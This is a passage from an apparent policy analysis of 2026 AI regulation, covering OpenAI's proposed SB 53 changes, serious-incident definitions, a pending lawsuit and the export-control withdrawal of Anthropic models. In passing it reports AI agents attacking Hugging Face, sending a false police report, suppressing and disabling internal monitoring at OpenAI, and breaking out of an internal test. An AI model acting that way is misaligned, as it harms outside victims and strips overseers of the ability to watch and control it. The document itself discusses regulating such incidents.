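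The August request is harder to interpret. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, yet Constantin reports that it became the first major laboratory to ask for changes that would strengthen the law. It wanted SB 53 to cover models still in training or evaluation, to make developers monitor them for serious incidents, and to require stronger cybersecurity throughout development. These changes would fill the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed, and they would also make OpenAI's competitors pay for the same monitoring. The request came ten days before the legislature's session ended, which left little time to pass anything.

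OpenAI's proposed definition of a serious incident covers only conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and expose its confidential information. The attack on Hugging Face would probably count. A false report to the police might not, because an agent can send one without getting past any controls. According to Boone, OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. That wouldn't count because it involved no other organisation, although a regulator would want that sort of early warning.

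It is too soon to measure the lawsuit's own effect. The lawsuit was three weeks old in early December, while the paper-mill study measured violations over the year after a fine, and OpenAI has not yet lost or paid anything. It would be a good sign if other developers added monitoring to internal tests and cited the complaint as a reason. If developers published fewer incidents while the number of outside victims stayed the same, that would be a bad sign.

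### Withdrawing two models by order

The harshest action of the year came on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls, rather than a lawsuit or a safety law, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

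Export controls restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, to protect national security and foreign policy. The department can use them quickly and without proving that a company broke a safety rule, and courts have only limited power to review its decisions. These features are useful if a model really is about to cause a disaster, but they also remove the stages at which a company could learn what is wrong and fix it.

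A 19-day withdrawal would put about $520 million of revenue at risk for a developer with $20 billion in annual turnover, half of it from the withdrawn models. That is close to the $600 million maximum fine the developer would face under the AI Act and more than 500 times the maximum for one SB 53 violation. Some customers would switch to older models, reducing the loss, but others might leave permanently for a competitor.

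A threat this large can deter a developer even if it is unlikely to be carried out, but only if the developer knows what to avoid. An executive order in June called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order said this was not a licensing requirement, but Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). A developer that wants to avoid Anthropic's experience has a strong reason to please officials, but it can't look up which test to run or which result would be acceptable.

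OpenAI cooperated when the government asked it to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6. Anthropic's experience may have influenced that decision, or OpenAI may have agreed anyway to keep a good relationship with a government that is also a customer. The limit applied to who could use the model after release, so it could not have prevented the incident in July, when agents running on a version of the same model broke out of an internal test.
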